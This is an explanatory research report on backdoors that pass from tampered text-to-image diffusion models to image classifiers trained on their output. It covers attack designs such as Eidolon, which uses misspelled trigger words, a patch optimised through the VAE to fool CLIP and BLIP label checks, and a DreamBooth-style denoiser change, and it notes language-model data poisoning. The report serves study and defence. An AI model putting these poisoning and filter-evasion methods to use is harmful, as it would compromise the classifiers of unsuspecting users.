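# Backdoors that spread from text-to-image diffusion models to classifiers trained on their images

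## How classifiers come to be trained on generated images

An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "cat" or "stop sign". It learns to do this from labelled examples, which are expensive because someone has to collect the photographs and record what each one shows. People who don't have enough photographs now have a cheaper option. They can download a text-to-image diffusion model, which produces pictures from written descriptions, use it to generate pictures of each class, and train the classifier on those. In this report, the generator is the diffusion model, the downstream classifier is the classifier trained on its pictures, and the user is the person who downloads the generator and trains the classifier.

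Training classifiers on generated images creates a security problem. Anyone can alter a generator before publishing it so that it puts a hidden visual signal, called a trigger pattern, into some of its images. A classifier trained on those images may then give the answer the attacker chose whenever the trigger pattern appears. Hidden behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present is called a backdoor.

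### One job from start to finish

Al Nahian, Almalky and colleagues (2026) observe in *Unleashing Stealthy Backdoor Pandemic by Infecting a Single Diffusion Model* that practitioners often use a third party's generator without adapting it to their field. In one of their experiments, a user wants to sort pictures into the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark, but has labels for only 4,000 of its photographs, 400 per class.

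The user downloads Stable Diffusion, an openly published generator, and writes prompts containing the class names, such as "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a truck". The user generates 10,000 images from these prompts, shrinks them to the size of the photographs, and labels each one with the class in its prompt. The user then adds them to the 4,000 photographs, trains a classifier on all 14,000 images, and tests it on photographs held back from training.

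Al Nahian and colleagues tested this with a generator they had already tampered with. A small network called ResNet-20 classified 80.01% of the test photographs correctly after training on the real photographs alone, and 83.03% after training on the set enlarged with generated images. The user in this scenario gets the three extra points of accuracy that make generated images attractive, but the classifier also acquires the backdoor.

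The label on a generated image comes from the prompt. Nobody looks at the image to decide what it shows, which saves labour. This is true even when the prompt is not text. *Training-Free Synthetic Data Generation with Dual IP-Adapter Guidance* (2025) prompts a generator with real photographs and gives each synthetic image the class of the photograph that prompted it. Training penalises the classifier whenever its answer differs from the label. If the prompt asked for a cat and the generator drew a dog, each pass over the data pushes the classifier towards calling that dog a cat. An untampered generator can make this mistake by accident. An attacker who can cause it on purpose, and only in images that carry the trigger pattern, can flip labels without touching the user's label file.

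Some users filter the generated images. *Data-Chain Backdoor* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the common procedure as prompting with class captions, discarding low-quality samples and mixing the rest with real images. But a quality filter will pass a sharp, well-lit picture of a dog labelled "cat". Catching mislabelled images requires a label check, in which the user runs each image through an independent vision model and discards those that do not match their label.

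### How common the practice is, and what it buys

Figures on how many classifiers depend on generated images are hard to find. *Examining the Expanding Role of Synthetic Data Throughout the AI Development Pipeline*, based on 29 interviews with AI practitioners and responsible-AI experts, calls it common practice to use one large generative model to make data for training or evaluating another, but does not establish how widespread the practice is. *Exploring the Equivalence of Closed-Set Generative and Real Data Augmentation* (2025) describes text-to-image diffusion models as a prominent source of training sets, since a few written descriptions are enough to produce a large one. Aiken, Branco and colleagues (2026), in *TEMPO-Diffusion*, list fields where researchers have tried this: histopathology, dermatology, infrared identification of people, face recognition, defect detection in factories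 and traffic sign classification. *MONET* (2026), an open dataset that tags every image with its source, is about 13% synthetic, but it is meant for training image generators rather than classifiers.

Research on backdoored generators relies on a handful of benchmark datasets:

- CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, among them airplanes, birds, cats and dogs, as *BadRSSD* (2026) summarises it; 50,000 of the images are for training.
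- CIFAR-100 has the same number and size of images but 100 classes, which leaves 500 training images for each.
- TinyImageNet is a cut-down version of the large photo collection ImageNet, with 200 classes and 100,000 training images of 64 by 64 pixels.
- ImageNet-10, as Lu and colleagues built it, consists of ten classes from a random 200-class sample of ImageNet, at 256 by 256 pixels.

Aiken and colleagues add two traffic-sign datasets. GTSRB has 43 classes of very uneven size, and their own dataset, CALISA, has 40 balanced classes of Canadian and US signs. The CIFAR and TinyImageNet images are very small, and an attack that works on them may not work on photographs of ordinary size.

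Generated images seem to help more when the user has fewer real ones. Lu and colleagues trained classifiers on one generated image for every real one, using an untampered generator. Accuracy rose from 93.8% to 94.53% on CIFAR-10 and from 82.4% to 86.2% on ImageNet-10. When they cut the real photographs to five per class and added 800 generated ones per class, they report a gain of over 10%. Al Nahian and colleagues used 40 labelled photographs per class from CIFAR-100 and a tampered generator. ResNet-20 reached 40.33% on the photographs alone, 46.52% with 5,000 generated images added and 49.23% with 20,000. The two groups used different networks and generators, so their numbers are not directly comparable, but both sets of results fit this pattern. The users who gain the most therefore also have the fewest real images to offset whatever the generator supplies.

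There is also a good deal of evidence that generated images can make poor training data. *On the Difficulty of Learning a Meta-network for Training Data Selection* (2026) warns that synthetic images differ from real ones in distribution and contain artefacts, so adding them indiscriminately can harm a classifier. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026) used thirteen open generators, released between 2022 and 2025, to make training data for 200 ImageNet classes, and concluded that modern text-to-image models fail as reliable generators of training data.

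Specialised fields may be even worse off. *Limitations of Synthetic Data Generation in Specialized Data-Scarce Domains* (2026) describes a test on five trauma classification tasks. Researchers hand-picked about 50 good images from each generation method that had worked at all, then gave them to classifiers trained on real data. Every classifier recognised these images more reliably than comparable real ones, which suggests that the generated images contained little that was new. Users in such fields therefore have a reason to look for a generator that somebody has already adapted to their task, and Aiken and colleagues expect an attacker to publish that kind of generator.

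### The parts of the generator

Stable Diffusion is a latent diffusion model. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, proposed this design because diffusion models that work directly on pixels could take hundreds of GPU days to train. Their remedy was to do most of the work on a compressed version of the image, and *Diffusion Models in Medical Image Inpainting* (2026), a recent survey, still explains the design in those terms. The user downloads three parts together:

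- The text encoder turns the prompt into a sequence of vectors, that is, lists of numbers that stand for its content.
- The denoiser is a neural network that forms a compressed image out of random noise, under the guidance of those vectors.
- The VAE (variational autoencoder) translates between pixels and the compressed image. Its encoder half compresses and its decoder half restores.

If the VAE compresses by a factor of 8 along each side, a picture of 512 by 512 pixels becomes a grid of 64 by 64 positions, each holding a few numbers. To train the denoiser, the developer compresses a real image, adds a known amount of random noise ε to the grid, and has the denoiser estimate that noise from three inputs: the noisy grid zₜ, the step number t and the encoded caption c. Writing N for the denoiser, training minimises the average over images, noise samples and steps of

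‖ε − N(zₜ, t, c)‖²

which is the squared distance between the noise the developer added and the noise the denoiser estimated.

*A-STAR* (2023) summarizes how a diffusion model generates a new image. The text encoder converts the prompt. The program fills a grid with pure noise, and the denoiser cleans it over many small steps. At each step, a mechanism called cross-attention lets every position in the grid draw on the words relevant to it. If the prompt mentions a cat and a bird, for example, the word "cat" acts mainly on the region where the cat is forming. After the last step, the VAE's decoder turns the grid into pixels in a single pass. Newer generators follow the same steps with different components. Stable Diffusion 3, for instance, has three text encoders and a transformer as its denoiser, whereas older versions use a convolutional network called a UNet.

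This path both helps and limits an attacker. The prompt influences the picture only through the text encoder, so if an attacker alters the encoder to return the vectors for "dog" when the prompt names a cat, the model will draw a dog even if the denoiser is intact. However, Rombach and colleagues designed the VAE to discard fine detail that people do not notice, so it can also remove a faint trigger pattern.

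### What a backdoor in a classifier does

In the earlier, classic demonstration, *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) considered users who pay someone else to train their network. Acting as the dishonest trainer, they took a dataset of 8,612 images of US traffic signs and added copies of some stop signs with a small picture pasted on, roughly the size of a Post-it note. They labelled those copies as speed-limit signs and trained a network on all the images. When the sticker was a yellow square, the network classified 90.3% of stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs; the rate was 93.7% with a flower and 94.2% with a bomb. They then photographed a stop sign near their office with a real yellow Post-it on it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

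The backdoored networks classified signs without a sticker about as accurately as a network trained without a backdoor, which averaged 90.0%. Average accuracy was 89.3% for the yellow-square backdoor, 90.2% for the flower and 87.1% for the bomb. A user who tests the network on ordinary photographs will see nothing wrong in these averages, because none of the photographs carries the sticker. Someone who checked each class separately might have noticed the bomb backdoor, since it lowered accuracy on speed-limit signs from 88.3% to 76.3%. Gu and colleagues also examined the neurons of a backdoored traffic-sign network and found groups that became active only when the sticker was present.

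In this example, the stop sign is the source class, which is what the image really shows, and the speed-limit sign is the target class, which is the answer the attacker wants. Researchers judge such an attack by its clean accuracy and its attack success rate (ASR). Clean accuracy is the classifier's accuracy on test images without the trigger pattern. ASR is the share of test images with the trigger pattern that the classifier assigns to the target class, so the ASR of the yellow square was 90.3%.

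The attack success rate (ASR) depends on which images are counted. Al Nahian and colleagues usually compute it over the nine source classes they attacked. For CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, they also report it over all classes, where it is lower for every network they list. They also report the median ASR over ten samples of the trigger pattern, because the generator draws the pattern slightly differently each time.

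The poison ratio is the share of training images that carry the trigger pattern, and it depends on which images are counted. If 500 of the 10,000 generated images in the CIFAR-10 job carried the pattern, the poison ratio would be 5% among the generated images but about 3.6% among all 14,000 training images.

Gu and colleagues used mislabelled poisoning, in which images carry the trigger pattern and a label that does not match what they show. Clean-label poisoning keeps the labels correct. In one experiment by Lu and colleagues, the attacker adds the pattern to pictures of golf balls, which keep the label "golf ball". No other class has the pattern, so the classifier learns to treat it as evidence of a golf ball, even when it later appears on something else. Clean-label poisoning is presumably harder, because the classifier can learn to predict the label from the ball itself, whereas in a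 mislabelled image only the pattern accounts for the label.

The two groups disagree about which method suits a tampered generator. Lu and colleagues dismiss mislabelled poisoning as ineffective here because the mismatch between picture and label would be obvious, but Al Nahian and colleagues based their attack, Eidolon, on this method. A user who takes every label from the prompt and never compares it with the picture will miss even an obvious mismatch. If the user runs a label check, the attacker needs images that a person would call dogs and the checking model would call cats.

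### What the attacker controls

The dishonest trainer in *BadNets* ran the whole training process and could change anything in it. An attacker who works through a generator controls much less. In the scenario of Aiken and colleagues, the attacker trains a tampered generator, posts it on a popular model hosting site and waits for users to download it. After that, the attacker has no access to the user's prompts, labels, photographs or training, and does not choose the classifier's network. But a single tampered generator can affect every classifier trained on its images.

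The generator must also remain useful. Lu and colleagues require that their attack keep image quality comparable to a clean generator's, that the images still match their prompts, and that adding them to the training data still raise the classifier's accuracy substantially. Otherwise, the user would probably discard the images and the attack would fail.

Many earlier backdoor attacks on diffusion models require the attacker to plant a signal in the random noise from which the generator starts. Aiken and colleagues object that an outsider cannot do this when the generator runs on the user's own machine. The backdoor therefore has to be activated by something that occurs in ordinary use. This can be a trigger word in the prompt that makes the generator draw the trigger pattern, as long as users will write that word without being told to. Other designs need no trigger word.

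Earlier work showed that a backdoor can survive retraining. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored network for US traffic signs and retrained its final layers on untampered images of Swedish signs. The resulting network's accuracy was 74.9% on clean signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger pattern, compared with 72.7% and 70.2% for a network retrained from a clean original. But the retrained network still contained the tampered network's earlier layers, whereas a classifier trained on a tampered generator's images contains no part of the attacker's model. The images and their labels have to carry the entire backdoor.

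Even then, the backdoor does nothing until the classifier receives an image with the trigger pattern on it. The attacker has to put the pattern there, and cannot tell from a download which classifiers have picked up the backdoor, so they would have to try the pattern and watch the answers. Some patterns are easier to add than others. A patch can go on the object itself, as the Post-it did, whereas a faint overlay across the whole picture generally requires access to the image file before it reaches the classifier.

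## What must hold for a backdoor to pass from generator to classifier

A tampered generator can produce thousands of images without infecting a classifier. The backdoor gets through only if four conditions hold while the user works in the ordinary way, and it stops at whichever one fails:

- Something in the user's normal routine activates the backdoor, such as a word in the prompt.
- The trigger pattern appears in the finished image, after the VAE's decoder has produced the pixels, and looks much the same each time. If it varied widely, the classifier would have no single signal to learn, and the attacker wouldn't know which pattern to use later.
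- The image survives the user's checks.
- The classifier can learn the link. The pattern has to turn up often enough, and it has to point to the target class rather than to all classes equally.

Activation, appearance and survival multiply. If the user generates n images, the number of poisoned images left for training is

n × a × r × s

where a is the share of prompts that activate the backdoor, r is the share of the resulting images that show the pattern, and s is the share of those that survive the checks. A value near zero for any of the three leaves the classifier almost nothing to learn from.

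Al Nahian and colleagues showed how much it can matter whether poisoned images survive filtering. They used BLIP, a model that answers questions about images, to check the labels of images from generators that had been tampered with in different ways. Only 0.5% of the images with a plain, fixed pattern passed, compared with 97.22% of those with the pattern that their attack, Eidolon, optimises to get past such checks. At those rates, if 5% of 10,000 prompts activated the backdoor and the pattern always appeared, the user would keep two or three poisoned images with the plain pattern and about 486 with the optimised one. The ResNet-20 classifiers they trained on the filtered CIFAR-10 sets had an ASR of 3.36% with the plain pattern and 99.76% with the optimised one.

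### The four proposed tests

Al Nahian and colleagues proposed four tests that a generator backdoor should pass if it is to spread to many classifiers. They call the tests necessary and report that only Eidolon passes them. An unsigned summary of *Unleashing Stealthy Backdoor Pandemic by Infecting a Single Diffusion Model* on the website Paper Notes sets them out as follows:

- Clean data quality: without a trigger word in the prompt, the generator still produces good training images.
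- Trigger consistency: with a trigger word in the prompt, the generator draws a consistent visual pattern, and the image ends up under the label of the target class.
- Label correctness: images with the pattern show no obvious label errors and pass a label check.
- Passive infection: a classifier that the user trains in the normal way learns to link the pattern to the target class, although the attacker has not touched its labels, data or training objective.

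Trigger consistency and label correctness correspond closely to appearance and survival in the chain above. Clean data quality gives the user a reason to keep the generator. Poor images could also carry a backdoor, but the user would be more likely to throw them away. Passive infection is the outcome the attacker wants, so it is necessary by definition. It would also be sufficient without the other tests, because a generator that passes it has already infected a classifier.

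The tests don't cover how often real users would activate the backdoor. Al Nahian and colleagues placed trigger words in the prompts at regular intervals, with a default poison ratio of 5%. Some triggers are misspellings of the target class, a choice they support with research that found 2.45 to 3 spelling mistakes per 100 words of ordinary writing. That research doesn't measure how often a particular misspelling appears in prompts for training images. Many users would write one template and have a script fill in the class names from a list. A misspelling in the list would affect every prompt for that class. A correct list would never activate the backdoor, so Eidolon could pass all four tests in the laboratory and still not infect these users' classifiers.

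The generated images need correct labels only if the user checks the labels. Pan, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *From Trojan Horses to Castle Walls*, trained classifiers on unfiltered images from poisoned generators and measured attack success rates above 50% in some cases, although they had not tried to disguise the mismatch between image and label.

The requirement that the label be wrong also seems to come from Eidolon's design rather than from the problem itself. Lu and colleagues spread a backdoor with correctly labelled images. Their attack would fail the labelling half of the trigger consistency test but easily pass the label correctness test, because its labels match its images. The tests are a reasonable checklist for attacks that use mislabelled poisoning and a trigger word, but they are a poor way to show that a generator is safe, because one that fails a test may still infect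 a classifier.

### Why earlier generator backdoors did not spread

Researchers had been putting backdoors into diffusion models for several years before Eidolon, mostly to control the images the models produced. *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?* (Chou, Chen and Ho, 2022) introduced an attack called BadDiffusion. It alters the training images and the steps in which the model adds and removes noise, so that a pattern planted in the model's input makes it produce an image the attacker chose. Fine-tuning a clean model for a few epochs, or passes over the training data, was enough to install the backdoor.

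Chou and colleagues warned that a backdoored diffusion model could do catastrophic damage to all downstream applications that depend on it. But they also reported that the model behaves like a clean one when its input lacks the trigger pattern. A user who starts from random noise never supplies that pattern, so the backdoor stays inactive and the classifier trains on clean images. Pan and colleagues class this attack, BadDiffusion, among those on unconditional models, which take no prompt, so a user couldn't ask for a cat or a truck.

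Even if a backdoor activates, the image it produces may not suit the attack. Aiken and colleagues observe that noise-based backdoors typically aim to produce pictures outside the model's normal range. Such a picture would stand out in a training set of cats and trucks. It would also be of little use for infecting a classifier, because it fills the whole frame and leaves no separate pattern that the attacker could later put on another object.

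Rickrolling the Artist, also from 2022, attacks the text encoder of a text-to-image model. According to the Chinese slides *扩散模型的后门攻击研究* (赵, 2025), inserting one character into the prompt, such as a non-Latin letter or an emoji, makes the generator add a chosen attribute to the picture or follow a hidden description in place of the user's. The attacker needs no access to the noise, but someone who types class names on an ordinary keyboard is unlikely to insert the character by accident. If it did get into a prompt for a cat, the generator might draw a dog, and the user would file it under "cat". That would be an ordinary label error, with no separate visual signal for the classifier to link with the target class.

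In BadT2I (2023), the attacker adds trigger words to captions in the training data and fine-tunes the generator on them. The pixel version of the attack puts a fixed patch in the image, the object version replaces one kind of object with another, and the style version changes the look of the whole image. Of the three, the pixel version comes closest to what an attack on a classifier would need, because the attacker could copy the patch onto a test image. But the patch helps only if it appears mainly under one label. If the trigger words were equally common in prompts for all ten classes, the patch would be equally common under all ten labels, so it would not help the classifier tell them apart.

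These attacks can be very reliable on the generator. BackdoorDM, a benchmark for backdoors in diffusion models, used GPT-4o to judge the pictures. The copy of its results on the website AlphaNeural lists success rates on Stable Diffusion 1.5 of 99.6% for BadT2I's pixel version, 96.8% for Rickrolling and 40.3% for BadT2I's object version. On Stable Diffusion 2.0, the rate fell to 67.7% for the pixel version and 83.7% for Rickrolling.

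Al Nahian and colleagues reportedly tested whether the same attacks reach a classifier. The Paper Notes summary gives results for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10:

| Generator backdoor | ASR in the classifier | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Eidolon | 99.66% | 82.85% |
| BadT2I, pixel version | 12.89% | 83.30% |
| BadT2I, style version | 6.59% | 83.22% |
| SBA | 3.01% | 83.46% |
| Rickrolling | 0.00% | 81.51% |
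| BadT2I, object version | 0.00% | 81.83% |

These numbers need some caution because the paper's supplement contains a matching result for Eidolon's row but no rows for the other attacks. It is also unclear from the summary whether the prompts contained those attacks' own trigger words. If the prompts lacked them, the backdoors were never active, and the low ASRs show only that an inactive backdoor has no effect. If the prompts contained them, the generators produced the attackers' images and the failure came later, most likely because the images carried no usable pattern or carried it under every label.

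The two ASRs of zero are also odd. The target class in these CIFAR-10 experiments was "cat", which networks easily confuse with other animals, so even an uninfected classifier with an accuracy of about 82% should label some of the other images as cats. An ASR of exactly zero may mean that there was no visual pattern to put on the test images, in which case it doesn't show that the infection failed.

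Arguably, the earlier attacks had a different purpose and should not be expected to spread unchanged. The comparison would have been a better test of Eidolon if it had adapted them, for instance by giving BadT2I's pixel version a trigger word that users would write only in prompts for the target class.

Backdoors in language models can also fail to spread because the prompts used to generate training data rarely activate them. In *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*, Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025) poisoned one model, had it answer a large set of questions, and counted how many answers would carry the attacker's content into a second model's training data. With standard backdoor attacks, the share was between 0% and 0.45%, although the attacks usually worked well on the poisoned model itself. They attribute this to the choice of questions, since at most 0.24% of the queries touched on the poisoned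 topic in four tests on datasets of between about 160,000 and 3.2 million queries. They conclude that poisoning a larger share of the first model's training data wouldn't help, because the attacker doesn't choose what the developer asks. Their own method, the Virus Infection Attack, hides the malicious text inside answers to unrelated questions. With only 2% of the training examples poisoned, it raised the share of contaminated answers to between about 20% and 67% for the standard backdoors, though in many cases it made the backdoor less reliable in the first model. Activation is easier to achieve when the target is an image classifier, since a user who wants pictures of garbage trucks is almost certain to write "garbage truck" in the prompt.

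### When the class name itself activates the backdoor

Pan and colleagues used this predictability, although they aimed to study poisoning, not to design an attack on classifiers. They asked whether the method of *BadNets* works on a diffusion model if the attacker changes only its training data. BadDiffusion also changes the training objective and the way the model generates images, and according to Pan and colleagues, Rickrolling and BadT2I change the objective too. The simpler method only requires someone to tamper with the training images and captions, so the person who trains and publishes the generator could be honest.

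The researchers picked a target class, then added a trigger pattern to training photographs of other classes and gave them the target class's caption. For example, a picture of a church might carry the pattern and the caption "A photo of a garbage truck". No real garbage truck carried the pattern. They then trained the generator in the normal way. They tested Stable Diffusion on two small sets of photographs, ImageNette (ten classes, with garbage truck as the target) and Caltech15 (fifteen classes, with binoculars as the target), and a simpler diffusion model on CIFAR-10 (with deer as the target).

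With 10% of the ImageNette training set poisoned, they generated 1,000 images from the garbage truck prompt and had a separately trained classifier sort them:

- 54% showed the trigger pattern and something other than a garbage truck.
- 19.4% showed the trigger pattern and a garbage truck.
- 26.1% were ordinary pictures of garbage trucks.
- 0.5% showed the wrong object without the pattern.

The pattern therefore appeared in 73.4% of the images. Pan and colleagues call this increase trigger amplification. Comparing 10% with 73.4% overstates the effect, because the two figures refer to different sets. If the ten classes are equal in size, poisoning 10% of the whole set puts the pattern in about half of the pictures captioned "garbage truck". The fair comparison is between about 50% and 73.4%, and Pan and colleagues' charts also compare rates within the target caption.

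On that comparison, the wrong objects are only slightly more common than in the training data. Most of the increase comes from the pattern appearing on garbage trucks, a combination absent from the generator's training data. The generator seems to have learned to associate the pattern with the caption, separately from the objects that first carried it.

Amplification occurred at every poison ratio charted. Stronger guidance, which makes the generator follow the prompt more closely, increased the effect, especially at a poison ratio of 10%. Amplification also occurred with correctly labelled poison and with BadT2I. Putting the pattern on photographs that appeared more than once in the training set made the generator produce more images that did not match the prompt.

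Prompts for other classes gave little sign that a generator was poisoned. Pan and colleagues measured image quality with FID, which measures the distance between a set of generated images and a set of real ones, so lower is better. On ImageNette, a clean generator scored 22.91 and the poisoned ones 22.88 and 22.94. However, FID compares the general look of the two sets and doesn't test whether each picture matches its prompt. BackdoorDM's results for this attack, which the benchmark calls BiBadDiff, are much worse. AlphaNeural lists an accuracy of 19.48% on Stable Diffusion 1.5, against roughly 84% for Rickrolling and BadT2I, and a success rate of 34.1%. The difference may come from the benchmark's settings, but a generator poisoned in this way may not always pass for a clean one.

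### How the poison ratio changes the result

The mix of images depends on how much of the generator's training set the attacker poisoned, which Pan and Yao summarize in the slides *Data Poison Diffusion Models* as "More Poison, More Mismatch". On ImageNette, with less than 5% poisoned, most of the images with the pattern showed a real garbage truck. From 5% upwards, images with the pattern and the wrong object became more common, and those with the pattern and a garbage truck became less common. Pan and colleagues call this a phase transition and think it happens because more poison strengthens the effect of the false captions.

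The change matters to a classifier because wrong objects with the pattern are mislabelled, while garbage trucks with the pattern have the right label. Pan and colleagues reasoned that a slightly poisoned generator might therefore turn mislabelled photographs into correctly labelled images, and that someone with a suspect dataset could use it as a filter. To test this, they trained one ResNet-50 classifier on the poisoned photographs and another on the same number of images from a generator trained on those photographs. They used three trigger patterns: two that they call BadNets-1 and BadNets-2, and WaNet, which warps the picture slightly. Each cell in the table below gives the ASR after training on the photographs, then the ASR after training on the generated images. The columns give the poison ratio of the photographs.

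| Dataset | Trigger pattern | 1% poisoned | 2% poisoned | 5% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNette | BadNets-1 | 87.1% → 0.7% | 98.2% → 14.5% | 99.4% → 55.6% |
| ImageNette | BadNets-2 | 64.6% → 1.4% | 85.5% → 8.5% | 96.3% → 10.4% |
| ImageNette | WaNet | 95.7% → 1.7% | 99.4% → 1.7% | 99.8% → 3.4% |
| Caltech15 | BadNets-1 | 95.5% → 1.3% | 99.1% → 8.4% | 99.8% → 9.6% |
| Caltech15 | BadNets-2 | 83.0% → 47.7% | 91.3% → 47.1% | 95.9% → 64.8% |
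| Caltech15 | WaNet | 90.0% → 29.6% | 98.8% → 35.2% | 99.8% → 52.4% |

Training on generated images lowered the attack success rate (ASR) in all eighteen comparisons, often by a large amount. With 1% of the photographs poisoned, the ASR on Caltech15 was still 47.7% and 29.6% for two of the three patterns, although Pan and colleagues write that it falls below 2% at that ratio. A ratio of 5% is not a reliable boundary either, since the ASR on ImageNette then ranged from 3.4% to 55.6%, depending on the pattern. The supposed filter also reduced clean accuracy by between 2.5 and 12.5 percentage points, with the larger losses on Caltech15.

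Images of garbage trucks with the pattern are a form of clean-label poisoning, the method on which Lu and colleagues built their attack. Pan and colleagues nevertheless assume that these images do not harm a classifier, because the picture still matches its label. The very low ASRs on ImageNette suggest that the classifiers there relied on the trucks rather than the pattern. Classifiers could rely on the pattern instead if it were more conspicuous or the objects were harder to recognise. This may partly explain the weaker results on Caltech15, but Pan and colleagues did not test this explanation.

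The comparison also stops at a poison ratio of 5%. At 10%, they had found that 54% of the garbage truck images were wrong objects with the pattern. If a user generated equal numbers of images for ten classes from that generator, about 5.4% of the whole set would be mislabelled and carry the pattern. Al Nahian and colleagues reached an ASR of 99.66% with only 5% of their generated images poisoned. Their pattern, classifier and dataset were different, so their result doesn't predict the ASR here, but it gives no reason to expect protection at 10%.

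Whether these results are reassuring or alarming depends on the comparison. The backdoor is weaker than it would be after training directly on the poisoned photographs, but that comparison applies to someone who has those photographs and is deciding what to do with them. For someone who downloads a finished generator, the alternative is an untampered generator, whose images would contain no trigger pattern to learn. An ASR of 55.6% therefore represents a backdoor that this user's classifier would not otherwise have. The user also can't tell from the download how much of the generator's training set was poisoned, which determines whether the result is nearly harmless or serious.

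## How a backdoored generator produces wrongly labelled training images

Pan and colleagues poisoned their generators by including false captions in the training data, so the generators drew the wrong objects. In Eidolon, Al Nahian and colleagues instead produce mislabelled images by altering two parts of a finished Stable Diffusion model, so that it draws the wrong object with a trigger pattern on it whenever the prompt contains a trigger word. Other prompts should still give ordinary pictures.

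Suppose a user wants pictures of cats and types "a photo of a ct". The altered text encoder gives the denoiser the vectors for a dog with a patch. The denoiser forms that picture, the VAE turns it into pixels, and the user saves it under "cat" because the prompt was meant to produce a cat. If the user runs a label check, the patch makes the checking model classify the image as a cat too. A classifier trained on enough of these images learns to associate the patch with the label "cat". The attacker must prepare each of these steps before publishing the model.

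### Trigger words that users type unprompted

The trigger word activates the backdoor and also determines the image's label, because the user labels the image with the class they meant to request. A misspelling of "cat" does both, since almost everyone who types it wants a picture of a cat. Al Nahian and colleagues asked ChatGPT for plausible misspellings of the target class's name, including typing errors, and used them as trigger words.

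They also tried correctly spelled words that are typical of the target class. One way to find them is to compare how often a word w occurs in captions for the target class with how often it occurs in all captions:

(share of target-class captions that contain w) ÷ (share of all captions that contain w)

With ten classes of equal size, this ratio reaches its maximum of 10 when the word appears only in captions for the target class. Words chosen because they were common in the target class's captions and rare elsewhere worked about as well as misspellings.

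Scattered typing errors are probably too rare to reproduce the tested conditions. At three spelling mistakes per 100 words, a user who typed 1,000 separate prompts for cats among 10,000 prompts for ten classes would misspell "cat" in about 30 of them. Even if all 30 misspellings were trigger words, only 0.3% of the generated images would carry the patch, less than the lowest share Al Nahian and colleagues tested, 0.5%.

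Typical words could occur far more often, depending on how the user writes prompts. Al Nahian and colleagues trained the text encoder on captions written by the language model Llama 2 and picked the words from those captions. The same words might well appear if a user has a language model write varied prompts, but they would never appear if the user only repeats "a photo of a cat".

### A patch that a vision model takes for the target class

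Any pattern can normally serve as a backdoor trigger if it is distinctive enough, because the classifier learns to associate it with the false labels in the training data. In tests on handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues gave the wrong labels to training images with a simple pattern, and their network misclassified more than 99% of test images that carried it. But a model used to check labels will still recognise a dog with a plain pattern added as a dog, so the check will discard the image if it is labelled as something else.

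Eidolon's patch is meant to change the checking model's answer. The attacker doesn't know which model a user will choose, so Al Nahian and colleagues optimised the patch against CLIP as a stand-in. CLIP scores how well a picture matches a piece of text, so it can sort pictures into a given list of classes without having been trained for that task (zero-shot classification).

Write x for a picture of a source class, δ for the patch, and x ⊕ δ for the picture with the patch pasted over part of it. Let F(cat | x ⊕ δ) be the probability that CLIP assigns to "cat". A reconstruction of the objective from the description in the paper's supplement is to choose δ so as to minimise the average, over many source-class pictures, of

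−log F(cat | x ⊕ δ)

This quantity is large when CLIP gives "cat" a low probability and falls towards zero as the probability approaches 1. The attacker keeps CLIP fixed, calculates how a small change to each pixel of the patch would affect the quantity, adjusts the pixels and repeats. Because the average covers pictures from all nine source classes, the patch has to work on trucks as well as dogs.

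The patch covers either 6.25% or 11.15% of the image. If the patch is square, the smaller size is 128 by 128 pixels in a 512 by 512 image, and 8 by 8 pixels after the user shrinks the image to CIFAR-10's format.

An adversarial patch is a pattern computed to make a trained model misidentify whatever it is placed on. It differs from a backdoor because, as *Rickrolling the Artist* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting, 2022) explains, poisoning manipulates a model's training, while an attacker creates an adversarial example for a model that is already trained. Eidolon uses the same pattern as an adversarial patch against the checking model and as the backdoor trigger for the downstream classifier.

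### Why the patch has to survive the VAE

A patch that fools CLIP when pasted onto an image may fail when a generator produces it. The denoiser works only on compressed images, so even if it learned the patch perfectly, the output would be a copy that had been encoded and decoded by the VAE. This process discards fine detail that the patch may need to fool CLIP.

Al Nahian and colleagues therefore include the VAE when they optimise the patch. Writing Enc and Dec for its two halves, the reconstructed objective becomes the average of

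−log F(cat | x ⊕ Dec(Enc(δ)))

The attacker still adjusts δ, but now judges it by what remains after the VAE compresses and restores the image. Details that the VAE would erase no longer improve the score, so the optimisation favours features that survive this process. The attacker doesn't alter the VAE, so a user who inspected the downloaded VAE would find nothing wrong with it.

Without the VAE step, the optimisation made almost no difference. Only 0.6% of the resulting images passed the label check with BLIP, about the same share as for a fixed, unoptimised pattern.

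A user might also replace the VAE with one of the other available versions. Al Nahian and colleagues generated the same images with three other VAEs, keeping the prompts, random seeds and rest of the model unchanged. The pictures looked very similar, and the patch remained visible. They conclude that the attack is robust to a change of VAE, but their only evidence is example pictures. They don't report how many of the new images passed the label check or how well a classifier learned from them. The patch would probably still work as a trigger, since a classifier can learn almost any consistent pattern. It is less clear whether the images would still pass the BLIP check, because the fixed pattern was also clearly visible and failed it.

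### Teaching the denoiser to draw the patch

The denoiser wasn't trained on images containing the patch, so the attacker has to train it to produce the patch. Al Nahian and colleagues did this by adapting DreamBooth, a method for adding a new subject to a generator from a handful of pictures. For instance, a user can pair a few photographs of their dog with a made-up word and train the generator until that word produces pictures of the dog.

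In Eidolon, the new subject is the patch. The attacker adds the optimised patch to a few pictures from each source class and gives them all the same made-up caption. The pictures show different objects, such as dogs, trucks and ships, and have only the patch in common, so the denoiser should learn to associate the caption with the patch rather than with any of the objects.

Let ẑₜ be the compressed patched picture with noise added up to step t, and let c* be the encoded caption. Training then minimises the average of

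‖ε − N(ẑₜ, t, c*)‖²

The attacker uses the usual training objective for a latent diffusion model and changes only the pictures and the caption. The trained denoiser then draws the patch when it receives the vectors for a nonsense phrase. No user would type that phrase, so the altered denoiser is harmless on its own.

The method needed changes for Stable Diffusion 3, whose denoiser is a transformer. When Al Nahian and colleagues first applied a similar objective to it, the model learned the patch too thoroughly and began to draw it in response to ordinary prompts. This would put the patch on images with every label, weakening its link to the target class, and users who noticed it would suspect the generator. Al Nahian and colleagues fixed this by adding a second term to the objective that penalises the denoiser for departing from its original behaviour on clean inputs. Some of the images were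 still grainy or had unnaturally sharp edges.

### How the text encoder flips the label

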